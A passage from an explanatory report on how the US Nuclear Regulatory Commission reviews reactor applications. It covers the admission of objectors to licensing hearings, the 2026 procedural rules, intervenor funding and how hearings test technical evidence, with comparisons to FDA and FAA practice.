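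The NRC defends the change by pointing to 94 operating reactors, nearly 70 years of experience and the end of the old agency's duty to promote nuclear power. The first two reasons are much stronger for another water-cooled plant than for a pebble-bed reactor. In the policy, the NRC also argues that the staff's consultations with the advisory committee, particularly over new designs, make a further check unnecessary. Five months later it issued the rule that narrows the committee's work. The committee will still consider new designs, so scrutiny will fall most for changes and extensions that the NRC considers routine.

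### What the reviewers can see for themselves

Drug reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) begin with more of the evidence than reactor reviewers usually have. A company that wants to sell a new drug submits the records of individual patients in its main trials, along with the plan it wrote for analyzing them. FDA statisticians rerun the company's analysis and vary it. For example, they may count patients who dropped out as treatment failures, or leave out a hospital whose results look too good. Inspectors visit some trial sites and compare the company's data with the patients' charts.

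In September 2000 a medical journal published results from a large trial in which the painkiller celecoxib appeared to be easier on the stomach than two older drugs. The article covered only the first six months of the trial, which lasted more than a year. The FDA's reviewers had the full results, which showed that most of the apparent advantage had gone by the end, but doctors who read only the article could not have known this.

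The FDA's method works because a drug trial produces many outcomes before approval. A new reactor has no comparable record, so reviewers have less to reanalyze. Even FDA reviewers can't examine an effect that a company never measured.

Aircraft certification relies more on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Regulators have delegated this way for decades, and flying became very safe in that time. The arrangement failed on the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

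In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing had made the program much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. In October 2019 a review panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

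The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, described a more direct failure. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an erroneous activation within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Four Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew of the result and did not tell the agency. Because of this delegation, the FAA depended on people whose employer wanted the plane approved to report facts that would have made the agency look harder. Later that year, Congress tightened the FAA's control over company employees with delegated authority.

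The NRC has always depended on tests that others carried out, and a new rule in October 2026 made that easier. Companies can now support a commercial application with data and analyses from reactor demonstrations run by the Energy Department or the Defense Department (now also called the War Department). According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, applicants must identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

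Commenters objected that the rule could bypass civilian oversight, since some military data may be classified and the departments may accept risks that the NRC would not. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the agency responded that it will still review each application independently and that its safety requirements have not changed. Chairman Nieh told senators in May that if an Energy Department project tests fuel, the NRC will examine the data but will not repeat the tests. According to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, he did not directly answer questions about how the agency would judge whether the data were valid.

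The Energy Department's data may well be better than an applicant's, and refusing to use them would waste good experiments. But the department also promotes nuclear power. The NRC justified its June policy partly by the separation between promoter and regulator, which is weaker if reviewers accept the promoter's conclusions along with its measurements. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for the raw results, including failed tests, as FDA reviewers do for clinical trials.

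Inspections also let a regulator collect its own facts. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that an internal NRC proposal would cut annual inspection hours at operating plants by 40 percent. An NRC employee told her that inspectors had found significant safety issues that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chairman, compared the plan with the self-inspections that overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima accident.

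### Who does the checking, and who pays

Independent codes and raw data are of little use without people who can interpret them. The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that most of the loss came from voluntary retirements. A 2024 law had given the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more, but in two years it used them only to award $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. The NRC had also repeatedly postponed the planning tool that would show which skills it lacks.

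The staff losses are not proof that reviews have become worse. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a defense of the agency's changes, stresses that most of the people GAO interviewed had no concern about the NRC's ability to ensure safety, and that hiring had overtaken departures by the spring. It also says the NRC took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia when it had far more staff. In September 2026 the agency approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small water-cooled reactor, after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Speed alone is weak evidence of how carefully the staff reviewed the design, and GAO thought it too soon to tell whether the new procedures had made up for the losses.

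Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told senators in May that the people who left were the most senior and experienced. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, he says that the agency had met its schedules while reviewing roughly one application at a time, but that he expected trouble when several different designs arrived together. He also doubted that the NRC had the right skills to review some advanced reactors. Opponents would also find it hardest to get expert help with applications of this kind.

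The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would remove another 196 full-time positions. Because the NRC recovers most of its costs through fees, a smaller budget mainly lowers the industry's bills. Applicants pay by the hour for a reviewer's extra questions. The fee system protects the agency from some swings in public spending, but it gives companies a reason to press for fewer hours. A reviewer with a fixed deadline can respond by skipping optional work, which usually includes doing her own calculations.

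### When reviewers disagree with their managers

A reviewer's doubts protect the public only if the people responsible for the schedule do not block them. The House report on the 737 MAX found that FAA managers had overruled agency specialists who wanted better protection for the rudder cables against debris from a failed engine.

The FDA handled a similar dispute more openly in 2016. Its reviewers thought a trial of 12 boys had not shown that eteplirsen worked against a fatal muscle disease. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, a senior official on the review, appealed to the FDA commissioner, who let the decision stand. The agency published the memos from both sides, so doctors and insurers could read the objections.

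NRC employees can file a formal "differing professional opinion", which a panel inside the agency considers. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The Associated Press made his objection public the next year, and the NRC rejected it soon afterward. An internal procedure can protect an employee from punishment without informing outsiders of the objection.

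Staff doubts about emergency cooling in the early 1970s became widely known because opponents could question agency engineers in a hearing. Such questioning depends on access to documents, which a separate NRC rule of November 2026 reduces. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that in new contested cases the staff will no longer have to give the parties a hearing file, the collection of documents on an application. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, sees a similar need for openness in rulemaking. It attributes the NRC's reputation to rules that technical staff draft and commissioners debate in public, where outsiders can see whether the commissioners depart from the staff's advice.

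## Getting an objection heard: standing, grounds, money and documents

Before a licensing board weighs any evidence about a reactor, it decides whether the objector may take part at all. The objector must have a stake in the license and offer at least one contention that meets the NRC's tests. For a new reactor, the deadline has usually been about 60 days after the agency announces that people may request a hearing. In that time the objector has to read the application, find an expert and file a petition, which the applicant's lawyers will contest.

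### Who may object

The Atomic Energy Act offers a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" by a license. The NRC interprets those words much as federal courts interpret their own rules on standing, so the objector must face a real injury that the license could cause and a ruling could prevent. A nearby resident who fears a radioactive release can qualify, but someone across the country who simply opposes nuclear power cannot.

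The 50-mile presumption that the board applied at Long Mott saves neighbors of a power reactor from proving each of these points. Someone who objects to a smaller facility, or to a minor change at an existing plant, has to explain how that activity could harm her. A group usually relies on a member who lives near the site and authorizes the group to act for her. States, counties and federally recognized tribes don't have to show standing for a reactor inside their boundaries, but they still need an acceptable contention.

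Boards have also had discretion to admit somebody without standing whose contribution might be useful, such as a scientist who lives far away, but they have rarely used it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's March proposal for new hearing rules, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), identifies only two cases since 2004. In one, the industry's trade association turned out to have standing anyway, and in the other the commissioners overturned the board. The proposal called for abolishing the option. A distant expert has to work through a local group instead, as the physicist Edwin Lyman did at Long Mott.

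### The tests for a contention

The NRC's tests for admitting a contention are in section 2.309(f)(1) of its regulations. Six apply to an ordinary license case, and a contention must pass all six to be admitted. A seventh applies only to hearings held shortly before a plant with a combined license starts up.

| What the petitioner must do | An objection that would fail |
|---|---|
| State the specific point of law or fact in dispute | "The reactor is unsafe" |
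| Briefly explain the basis for the objection | A claim with no reason behind it |
| Show that the issue is within the scope of the case | A complaint about the company's other plant |
| Show that the issue is material to a finding the NRC must make | An error that could not change the decision |
| Give supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources | A worry that some test may have gone badly |
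| Show a genuine dispute with the applicant, citing the parts of the application in question or naming what is missing | Criticism that ignores the applicant's answer to it |

The petitioner doesn't have to prove its case at this stage. A reasoned opinion from a qualified expert can be enough, and the board is not meant to decide who is right. But to judge whether an expert has seriously engaged with a calculation, the board has to form some view of the calculation, so in practice it can be hard to avoid considering who is right.

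A petitioner can object that the application leaves something out, which lawyers call a contention of omission, or that what it contains is wrong, a contention of adequacy. An omission is easier to establish, because the petitioner only has to point to the requirement and the gap. It is also easier for the applicant to fix. Once the applicant files the missing material, the objection is moot, even if the material is poor, and the petitioner has to write a new objection to its quality, usually within 30 days.

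### Why the Long Mott board admitted one objection and rejected another

Waterkeeper's financial objection suited these tests well. The exemption that Long Mott Energy wanted had conditions, so the group could compare them with the application and argue, without laboratory data, that the application didn't meet them. The issue was also plainly material, because the NRC could not issue the permit without a finding on the company's finances.

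The objection about fuel had more to do with safety, and it came with Lyman's figures on accident temperatures. The board faulted how Waterkeeper had dealt with the application, which corresponds to the requirement for a genuine dispute. To meet that requirement, a petitioner has to identify the passages of the application that deal with the subject and explain what is wrong with them, so a sound general criticism of the design isn't enough. The stage of the case probably also weakened the objection, because an applicant for a construction permit may leave some safety research unfinished.

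There is reason to expect that objections about finances or procedure usually pass the tests more easily than technical ones, though one case can't show this. Financial and procedural requirements are written in the regulations, so anyone can compare them with an application. An objector who doubts how fuel will behave at 1,800 degrees needs evidence from outside those documents, and most of it belongs to the applicant and its suppliers.

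### The tightening of 1989 and 2004

Until 1989 a petitioner had to state the basis of an objection with reasonable specificity but did not have to show its evidence. The commissioners later complained that boards had spent time on contentions based on little more than speculation, and that some intervenors had no case of their own and hoped to build one by questioning the applicant's witnesses. In August 1989 the agency began to require petitioners to provide supporting facts or expert opinion at the start and to show a genuine dispute over the application. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the change, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in 1990.

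The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) then overhauled the hearing itself. The agency said it wanted procedures that suited different kinds of license and made better use of everyone's limited resources. Petitioners had been able to request a hearing first and work on their contentions afterward, but now had to file both together. The strict tests also now applied to informal cases, where petitioners had previously only needed to describe their areas of concern. In most cases, the parties could no longer take depositions or send each other written questions, and had to exchange relevant documents instead. A federal appeals court in Boston upheld the new procedures later that year, though the judges thought the changes might come close to the limit of what the law allowed.

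In 2004 the NRC was preparing for a wave of applications, and it gave the same reason for its 2026 proposal. It is sensible to look for savings before such a wave, but that is also when the agency is likely to see the most unfamiliar designs.

The rate at which boards admit objectors depends on whether one counts petitions or contentions. At Long Mott, one group asked for a hearing and the board admitted it, so the success rate by petition was 100 percent. By contention it was one in five, and lower still if one counts only the portions the board admitted. Admission rates are also a poor measure of how strict the tests are, because strict tests discourage weak petitioners from filing, which may raise the share admitted. Many cases have no objector. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, opponents challenge only a small number of the many routine amendments to reactor licenses.

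### Objections to the rules themselves

A licensing board won't hear an argument that an NRC regulation is wrong. Questions common to many plants, called generic issues, belong in rulemaking, where the agency proposes a rule, takes written comments and settles the point for everyone. If every board could reopen these questions, opponents could raise the same one at each of the country's 94 reactors, and two boards might give different answers.

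In 2006, Massachusetts tried to argue in the license extension cases for the Pilgrim and Vermont Yankee plants that the NRC had underestimated the risk of a fire in spent fuel pools. The agency had already treated the risk as a generic matter, so it refused to hear the argument in either case and said the state could petition for a new rule instead. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2008, and the NRC denied the petition later that year.

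A petitioner can ask the commissioners to waive a rule for one plant but must show special circumstances that the rule's drafters didn't consider and that set the plant apart from others. A flaw that affects every plant therefore fails this test.

However, rulemaking can give opponents more power than a hearing. People who comment on a proposed rule can generally challenge it in court. In 2012 several states and environmental groups persuaded the appeals court in Washington to strike down the NRC's findings on long-term storage of spent fuel. The agency then stopped issuing final reactor licenses that depended on those findings for the two years it took to write a new rule, a halt that no single contention could have caused.

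The exclusion matters most for standard designs. When the NRC certifies a reactor design by rule, later boards may not revisit the issues that the certification settled. Someone who lives near a proposed reactor of that design can dispute the site and the owner's finances but not the design. She could have contested the design years earlier in the rulemaking, but she had no reason to follow it because nobody had yet proposed to build the reactor near her.

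### What happens to people the NRC never admits

In 2021 the NRC licensed a private company to store spent reactor fuel in Andrews County, in west Texas. The licensing board had admitted only one contention, from the Sierra Club, and later dismissed it as moot. The NRC refused a request to intervene from Fasken Land and Minerals, a company with oil and gas interests in the region. Texas did not ask to intervene, but it commented on the environmental review and wrote to the agency about its concerns.

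Texas and Fasken then sued, arguing that the NRC had no authority to license private storage away from a reactor. An appeals court agreed to hear them and ruled in their favor. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* on June 18, 2025, without deciding whether the agency had the authority.

The case depended on the Hobbs Act, which governs court challenges to NRC licenses and allows only a "party aggrieved" to sue. The majority compared this phrase with the wording of a law passed four years earlier, which let any "person" aggrieved by an agency sue, and concluded that Congress must have meant something narrower by "party". The Atomic Energy Act supported that reading, since it requires the NRC to admit an affected person "as a party". Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that Texas and Fasken had participated enough in the licensing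 proceeding to count as parties.

Someone whom the NRC turns away can challenge the refusal in court, but the judges will then consider whether the agency applied its admission rules properly, not whether the license was lawful. Fasken had already lost such a challenge in the appeals court in Washington, and the Supreme Court would not let it reopen the question in a suit against the license. According to the analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, the justices left open whether they would have agreed with the refusal if the challengers had appealed it to them.

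After this decision, the NRC's admission tests also control who can go to court. A state that only comments on a license loses its right to sue, even if the agency responds poorly to every comment. States now have a strong reason to petition early with at least one contention that will be admitted, even in cases where they would once have only sent a letter. The ruling may therefore lead to more contested cases, an outcome that the applicants who welcomed it presumably did not want.

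### Breadth, lawyers and evidence

Opponents of the McGuire nuclear plant, near Charlotte, North Carolina, filed a petition that raised 223 issues. The list shrank to about a dozen. A long list takes much less work to write than to answer. If the applicant, the staff and the board each spent four hours on every issue, a petition of that size would take about 2,700 hours of work before anyone had tested a claim.

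Raising many issues also hurts the opponent, because each contention that survives needs evidence. Suppose a local group can afford 200 hours of an expert's time at $300 an hour, or $60,000. That is about 17 hours for each of a dozen issues, which is hardly enough to read the relevant chapters. All 200 hours would be about 1 percent of the 18,000 hours that the Breakthrough Institute's figures imply for the staff's review of a small test reactor.

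At Catawba, another plant of the same utility in South Carolina, the intervenors had no lawyer and could not get their evidence into the record. A board accepts evidence only if it is relevant and reliable, and it usually expects a qualified witness to vouch for a document and answer questions about it. If a group submits a government report without such a witness, the board may give it no weight, even if the report is accurate and important.

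In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cited problems of this kind as a reason to keep non-lawyers from representing anyone but themselves. It complained that non-lawyers representing others had often misunderstood the procedure, filed papers the rules did not permit and made arguments that a board had no power to consider. This may be true, but the restriction would have shut out any neighborhood association that could not afford a lawyer, even though its members could still have appeared for themselves. Small towns and counties would have needed a lawyer too.

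### Paying for expertise

In 1976 the NRC decided that it would not generally pay intervenors, and since the early 1980s Congress has barred the agency from covering their expenses. American opponents depend on donations, volunteers, foundations and occasionally a sympathetic state government. Defenders of the ban usually argue that taxpayers, or the companies whose fees support the NRC, should not have to pay for one side of a lawsuit.

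Ontario took the opposite approach in its Intervenor Funding Project Act, passed in 1988, which made the company seeking approval pay its opponents in advance. The act covered hearings before the province's energy and environmental boards. A panel of board members not hearing the case decided who got money. Applicants had to show that they represented a distinct interest relevant to the case, lacked the means to present it and had tried to raise money elsewhere. The panel also considered whether they had tried to work with similar groups, and it expected a plan for spending the money.

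The largest test was a hearing on Ontario Hydro's long-term electricity plan, which included as many as ten new reactors. Intervenors received more than C$20 million. Ontario Hydro withdrew the plan in early 1993, after demand forecasts fell. The hearing therefore never reached a decision, and it is hard to say what the money achieved. The hearing made the scheme look expensive, and the province let the act expire in 1996.

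Canada's reactor regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, has offered participant funding since 2011 and recovers the cost from the companies it licenses. A committee separate from the commission's staff recommends the awards, which are typically far smaller than the Ontario ones. Indigenous nations, local groups and individuals use them to hire experts and attend hearings. But an intervenor normally gets a short time to speak, and only the commissioners question the applicant, so funded participants have little opportunity to test its answers.

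New Mexico had the most ambitious arrangement in the United States, and it operated outside NRC licensing. The federal Energy Department wanted to bury radioactive waste from weapons production in salt beds near Carlsbad, at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP). In 1978 the department agreed to pay for a small team of scientists and engineers, the Environmental Evaluation Group, to examine the project for the state. The group had a permanent staff, read the department's technical work as it came out, and published its own reports, but it was not a party to a case.

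In 1981 New Mexico sued the department, which agreed in a settlement to study the site further. The group pressed the department to deepen a borehole north of the planned repository. The drill struck pressurized brine, which could carry waste to the surface if someone later drilled through the repository, and the department moved the planned storage rooms south, away from the borehole. The group also objected that the first design for the containers that would carry the waste by road had only one sealed layer, and the department replaced it with a design that had two.

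These findings concerned the physical site and equipment, and the group made them before the repository opened in 1999. The group probably benefited from having funding for years rather than weeks, and from asking for new data. An intervenor in an NRC hearing normally can't request new data and has to argue from what already exists. The group was vulnerable because the Energy Department, whose project it criticized, also funded it. The department ended its support in 2004, and the group closed.

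Ontario's separate panel protected better against that kind of pressure, while New Mexico's standing team was better at finding problems. A regulator could combine the two by charging applicants a fee and letting an independent body use the money to hire a long-term technical team. The regulator would still have to decide whose interests the team served. The Environmental Evaluation Group worked for the people of one state, but a reactor's opponents may include a fishing group, a rival energy company and neighbors who agree on little besides opposing the plant.

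### Documents an opponent can and cannot see

An objector prepares its petition from public documents. The application and most of the correspondence between the NRC and the applicant go into ADAMS, the agency's online library. Companies can withhold trade secrets, and the agency withholds security information. An objector that needs nonpublic documents has to ask for them almost at once, show that it probably has standing, explain why it needs them and agree to keep them confidential.

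At Long Mott, Waterkeeper received the nonpublic documents shortly before its main petition was due. The procedure gave it extra time for objections based on those documents, which it used to raise its fifth contention. But a reader who finds something surprising in a confidential table will often want to go back to the public chapters, and the deadline for objecting to those may have passed by then.

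Boards have occasionally made allowances. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, when security information became unavailable, a board extended the time to request a hearing on the McGuire and Catawba plants because it found the circumstances unavoidable and extreme. The March 2026 proposal cited that finding as the standard a party should have to meet when an extension might delay a license.

Once a board admits a contention, the parties must exchange documents relevant to it, but not documents on other subjects. Waterkeeper's admitted contention was about money, so it had no right to the results of fuel tests. A petitioner whose technical objection fails for lack of evidence therefore can't use an easier objection to obtain that evidence.

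Until the November 2026 change, the staff also had to assemble the hearing file. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that the file was a burden and of little use, because it covered the whole application, not just the contested part, and because anyone could now search the agency's library. That breadth was inefficient for the lawyers but helped opponents who were still looking for problems. The agency also proposed ending most of the staff's other required disclosures, arguing that the staff is neutral and that the applicant has the stake in the outcome.

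The staff may be neutral about the license, but it often takes a side on a contention. An opponent would especially like to see the staff's internal doubts. The hearing file and the disclosures were poor ways to find them because parties seldom had to hand over internal documents, and the new rule expressly excludes some of these.

The critics included Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that represents applicants. It told the agency in April that simplifying the hearing file would be better than abolishing it. The firm also thought the proposed 20-day limit was too short for a careful search for relevant documents. An applicant that misses a document in a rushed search risks a dispute over it later, so it may prefer a slower, more complete exchange.

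### What the November 2026 rule kept and dropped

The NRC published its final rule on November 3, 2026, as part of a wider effort to set firm deadlines for hearings. The rule applies to contested proceedings announced on or after December 3. National Law Review describes it as the most significant change to the agency's hearing procedure since 2004, although the agency dropped two of the proposals that would have affected opponents most.

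| Subject | Proposal of March 2026 | Final rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Groups, companies and governments appear only through a lawyer | Dropped |
| Early evidence | The applicant answers each objection with evidence before the board decides whether to admit it | Dropped |
| Legal basis | The petitioner names the legal requirement behind each objection | Adopted |
| Type of objection | The petitioner states whether the application omits something or gets it wrong | Adopted |
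| Staff hearing file | Abolish it | Adopted |
| Draft documents | Parties need not disclose nonpublic drafts | Adopted, with a similar exclusion for certain internal communications |
| Late objections | After a set date, a new issue must meet the standard for reopening a closed case | Adopted |

The agency dropped the lawyer requirement after public comments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Under the proposal on early evidence, an objector would have seen the applicant's evidence within about 25 days, much sooner than usual, but would then have had seven days to answer it. A company with engineers on staff could have met that deadline more easily than a group whose expert had another job. Pillsbury disliked the proposal because the applicant would have spent money on unused evidence if the board rejected the objection, and because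 the extra material might complicate what should be a simple decision on whether to admit the objection.

The NRC stresses that the rule leaves standing and the basic admission test unchanged. The duty to name a legal requirement is a modest addition, since good petitions already named one, but a petitioner without a lawyer may struggle to find the right one. The rule on late objections could matter more. An issue that arises after the set date has to be timely and significant, and the petitioner has to show that it would probably change the outcome.

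Outsiders often learn about a weakness from the staff's questions and findings, many of which come late in a review. Under the old practice, opponents could keep a case open until the staff had finished by continually filing new objections, even if the board rejected every one. The NRC had good reason to want to stop this. But an opponent that first reads about a problem in the staff's safety evaluation will now have to persuade the board that the problem would probably change the decision, before the opponent can question the engineers who found it.

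### How strict should admission be?

The first argument for strict tests is that staff time is scarce. The engineers who answer a contention are often the same people reviewing the design, so a weak objection can distract them from a real problem. The applicant has published a long, detailed application, and it seems fair to expect a serious critic to name the page that is wrong. In a 2004 case the commissioners wrote that the rules demand "discipline and preparedness" from petitioners. A precise objection also improves the hearing, because both sides know what evidence to bring.

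Lawyers who follow the industry add that contests often concern issues with little bearing on safety or the environment. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes long and costly litigation over such issues. That is an interested view, but the Long Mott case gives it some support. The case also suggests that strict tests may be part of the cause, since hearings will seem to have little to do with safety if the tests admit an objection about money and reject one about fuel.

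Critics object that the tests require petitioners to support a claim before they can see the documents that would support it. A clue made the difference for the opposing parties in Block's experiment, but it is often not enough under the NRC's tests. For example, an engineer may suspect that a supplier's tests went badly because the application reports fewer of them than she would expect. Her suspicion is a good reason to ask a question but poor grounds for a contention. The staff can ask the question, but she has to rely on them to do so.

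Suppose, as an invented example, that petitioners raise 100 objections, 10 of which point to real defects. A lenient test admits all 10 and half of the other 90, for 55 hearings. A strict test admits 5 of the real ones and 9 of the others, for 14 hearings. If each hearing costs $1 million, the strict test saves $41 million but turns away 5 real defects. If the staff find 3 of those anyway, 2 are missed, and the strict test is worthwhile only if they would cost less than about $20 million each. A serious reactor defect could easily cost more than that, while a gap in the paperwork would cost far less.

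The right degree of strictness depends on the subject of the objection, but the NRC applies the same tests to a dispute about financing as to one about fuel. It could require less initial support for objections about severe accidents in unfamiliar designs. Its boards could still dismiss these objections without a full hearing if the documents the parties exchange resolve them, as boards can now.

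A narrower change would let a petitioner's expert read one specified set of nonpublic test results, under a confidentiality agreement, before the board rules on the objection. A week of reading at $300 an hour would cost about $12,000. The petitioner could cite any bad results in its objection, but would have little left to argue if the results were good.

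## How a hearing tests technical evidence

Any party can ask the board to rule on an admitted contention without a hearing once the exchange of documents leaves no real dispute about the facts. Contentions that the board doesn't resolve this way and the parties don't settle go to an evidentiary hearing. Lawyers and engineers have argued for decades about who should question the experts at these hearings.

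### From written testimony to a decision

The parties submit most of their evidence in writing before the oral hearing. If the Long Mott board had admitted Edwin Lyman's objection about fuel above 1,600 degrees Celsius, Waterkeeper would have filed his written testimony, and the applicant and the NRC staff would have filed theirs. Expert witnesses describe their qualifications, explain their calculations and attach exhibits, such as test reports, drawings and pages of the application. The parties then answer each other in written rebuttals.

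Written testimony suits engineering disputes because nobody can recite failure rates for thousands of fuel particles from memory, and an opposing expert needs days to check a calculation. In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to keep relying mainly on written filings, for clarity and precision, and to let boards hold oral sessions when necessary. But lawyers and experts polish written testimony and address only the questions they choose.

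In an oral session, a board often seats the experts from all sides together and questions them in turn. In the Long Mott example, a judge might ask how many particles the laboratory heated to 1,800 degrees, for how long, and how the worst batch compared with the average. The NRC explained in 2011 that limited-appearance statements by residents are not evidence but may still help the board.

After the session, each party proposes findings of fact and cites the evidence for each. The board then writes an initial decision that explains which evidence it accepted and why. It can rule for the applicant, refuse the license, or attach a condition, such as a lower power limit or fuel tests that the company must pass before it starts the reactor. Conditions suit engineering disputes, where the doubt often concerns one component or one temperature range. But they can also postpone the hard question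 until after the hearing, when the opponent has no right to question witnesses about what the staff decide. NRC precedent therefore lets a board leave only fairly mechanical checks to the staff.

The losing party can ask the commissioners to review the decision. *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (Cohen, 1979) describes an appeal board that reviewed cases before the commissioners did, but the NRC abolished these boards in 1991. A licensing board's decision normally takes effect at once, so the agency can issue a license while an appeal is pending. Unless the commissioners or a court halt the work, the plant may be half built by the time an opponent wins.

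### Who has to prove what

The applicant bears the burden of proof, so it must show that the plant more likely than not meets the disputed requirement. The intervenor only has to produce enough evidence to make the issue a real one.

Suppose a rule allowed no more than 1 fuel particle in 10,000 to fail in an accident. The applicant's expert estimates half that rate, and the opponent's expert estimates three times the limit. The applicant wins if the board thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the true rate is below the limit, and loses if the board puts the chance at 45 percent, even if the opponent hasn't proved her own figure. A 40 percent chance of breaking a safety limit is tolerable only if the limit leaves a wide margin before anyone gets hurt.

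In practice, the applicant's burden of proof is lighter than the rules imply. By the time of a hearing, the regulator's staff have usually satisfied themselves on the disputed point, so their witnesses tend to support the applicant's. A board is supposed to give the staff's testimony no more weight than any other party's, but it will find it hard to ignore that two teams of engineers agree and only one part-time expert disagrees.

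The November 2026 rule changes this a little, because the hearing no longer waits for the staff to finish their review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the hearing will begin as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. Staff engineers may then testify before they have a finished conclusion to defend, which may make them more willing to admit doubts. But the board may rule on a calculation that the applicant later replaces, as Long Mott Energy replaced parts of its application.

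### Judges who can follow a calculation

A licensing board usually consists of a lawyer, who presides, and two members with technical training, such as a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist. Congress authorized such panels in 1962. The judges work for the NRC but are independent of the staff who review applications. In 2026 the agency cited the judges' technical knowledge, experience and ability to concentrate on hearings as reasons to keep them in charge of contested cases.

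Judges with technical training make it less likely that the better speaker wins regardless of the evidence. In 2007 a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) board heard a dispute about Oyster Creek, a New Jersey reactor whose steel containment shell had corroded in the 1980s. Local groups wanted the company that owned it to measure the shell's thickness more often during a 20-year license extension. The board ruled for the company, but Anthony Baratta, a nuclear engineer on the panel, wrote separately that the company should first do a more realistic three-dimensional analysis of the shell's strength. The company committed to such an analysis, and the NRC renewed the license in 2009.

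A panel of two can't cover every field, though, and an engineer who knows containment shells may know little about the chemistry of coated fuel. A judge's private knowledge also creates a fairness problem, because a party can't rebut a belief that nobody has mentioned. Good judges put their doubts to the witnesses so that the answers go on the record.

The judges also have limited power to raise issues themselves. NRC rules require the board to find that a matter is serious and get the commissioners' approval before it takes up an issue that no party has raised. If a judge reading the Long Mott application for a dispute about money had noticed a flaw in the fuel analysis, the board would have needed to take both steps before holding a hearing on it.

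### Formal and informal hearings

The Atomic Energy Commission once believed that the Atomic Energy Act required a formal hearing, much like a civil trial, in every contested case. The NRC now considers an informal hearing enough for everything except uranium enrichment plants. It adopted informal procedures for most reactor cases in 2004.

| | Formal hearing | Informal hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hearing | Parties can take depositions and send each other written questions | Parties exchange relevant documents but normally can't demand anything more |
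| Who questions the witnesses | The parties, with the judges adding their own questions | The judges, using questions that the parties propose; a party may cross-examine if the board finds it necessary for an adequate record |
| Main use since 2004 | Enrichment plants, and disputes that depend on an eyewitness's honesty or on somebody's motives | Most reactor licensing disputes |

The ban on further demands also protects the NRC's own personnel, according to the rules for informal hearings in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

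The table divides cases based on a theory about what cross-examination is good for. Hostile questioning can show that a witness is lying or misremembers an event, but it seems a poor way to check a heat-transfer calculation. On this theory, an opponent with a technical objection loses little when the judges ask the questions.

Citizens Awareness Network, an anti-nuclear group in New England, and other organizations challenged the 2004 rules in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States*. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act guaranteed a formal hearing, and that the general law on agency procedure therefore entitled them to pretrial discovery and cross-examination.

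The federal appeals court in Boston held that the new procedures would be lawful whether or not the Atomic Energy Act required a formal hearing, so it did not decide that question. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the general rules for formal hearings, doesn't mention discovery and gives a party only as much cross-examination as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" may require. The NRC had assured the court that its boards would allow cross-examination whenever that standard called for it. The judges relied on this assurance and warned that they would be open to a new challenge if the agency applied the rules more narrowly.

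Much of the outcome depends on the board. An opponent who wants to cross-examine a witness has to explain why the judges' own questions won't be enough, often before she knows how the witness will answer.

### What an emergency cooling system has to do

The best-known test of cross-examination in nuclear regulation was a national hearing on emergency cooling. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive products in its fuel continue to decay. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 7 percent of full power, or more than 200 megawatts in a large plant. If a main pipe broke in a water-cooled reactor, most of the water would flash to steam and escape in well under a minute. The emergency core cooling system, a set of tanks, pumps and pipes, is meant to then flood or spray the core with water.

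Cooling water needs to arrive quickly because heat damages the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. The tubes swell as they overheat, which can block the channels the water flows through. At around 1,200 degrees Celsius, their zirconium alloy reacts quickly with steam, which releases more heat and hydrogen and leaves the metal so brittle that cold water can shatter it. If the core stays uncovered, it will melt.

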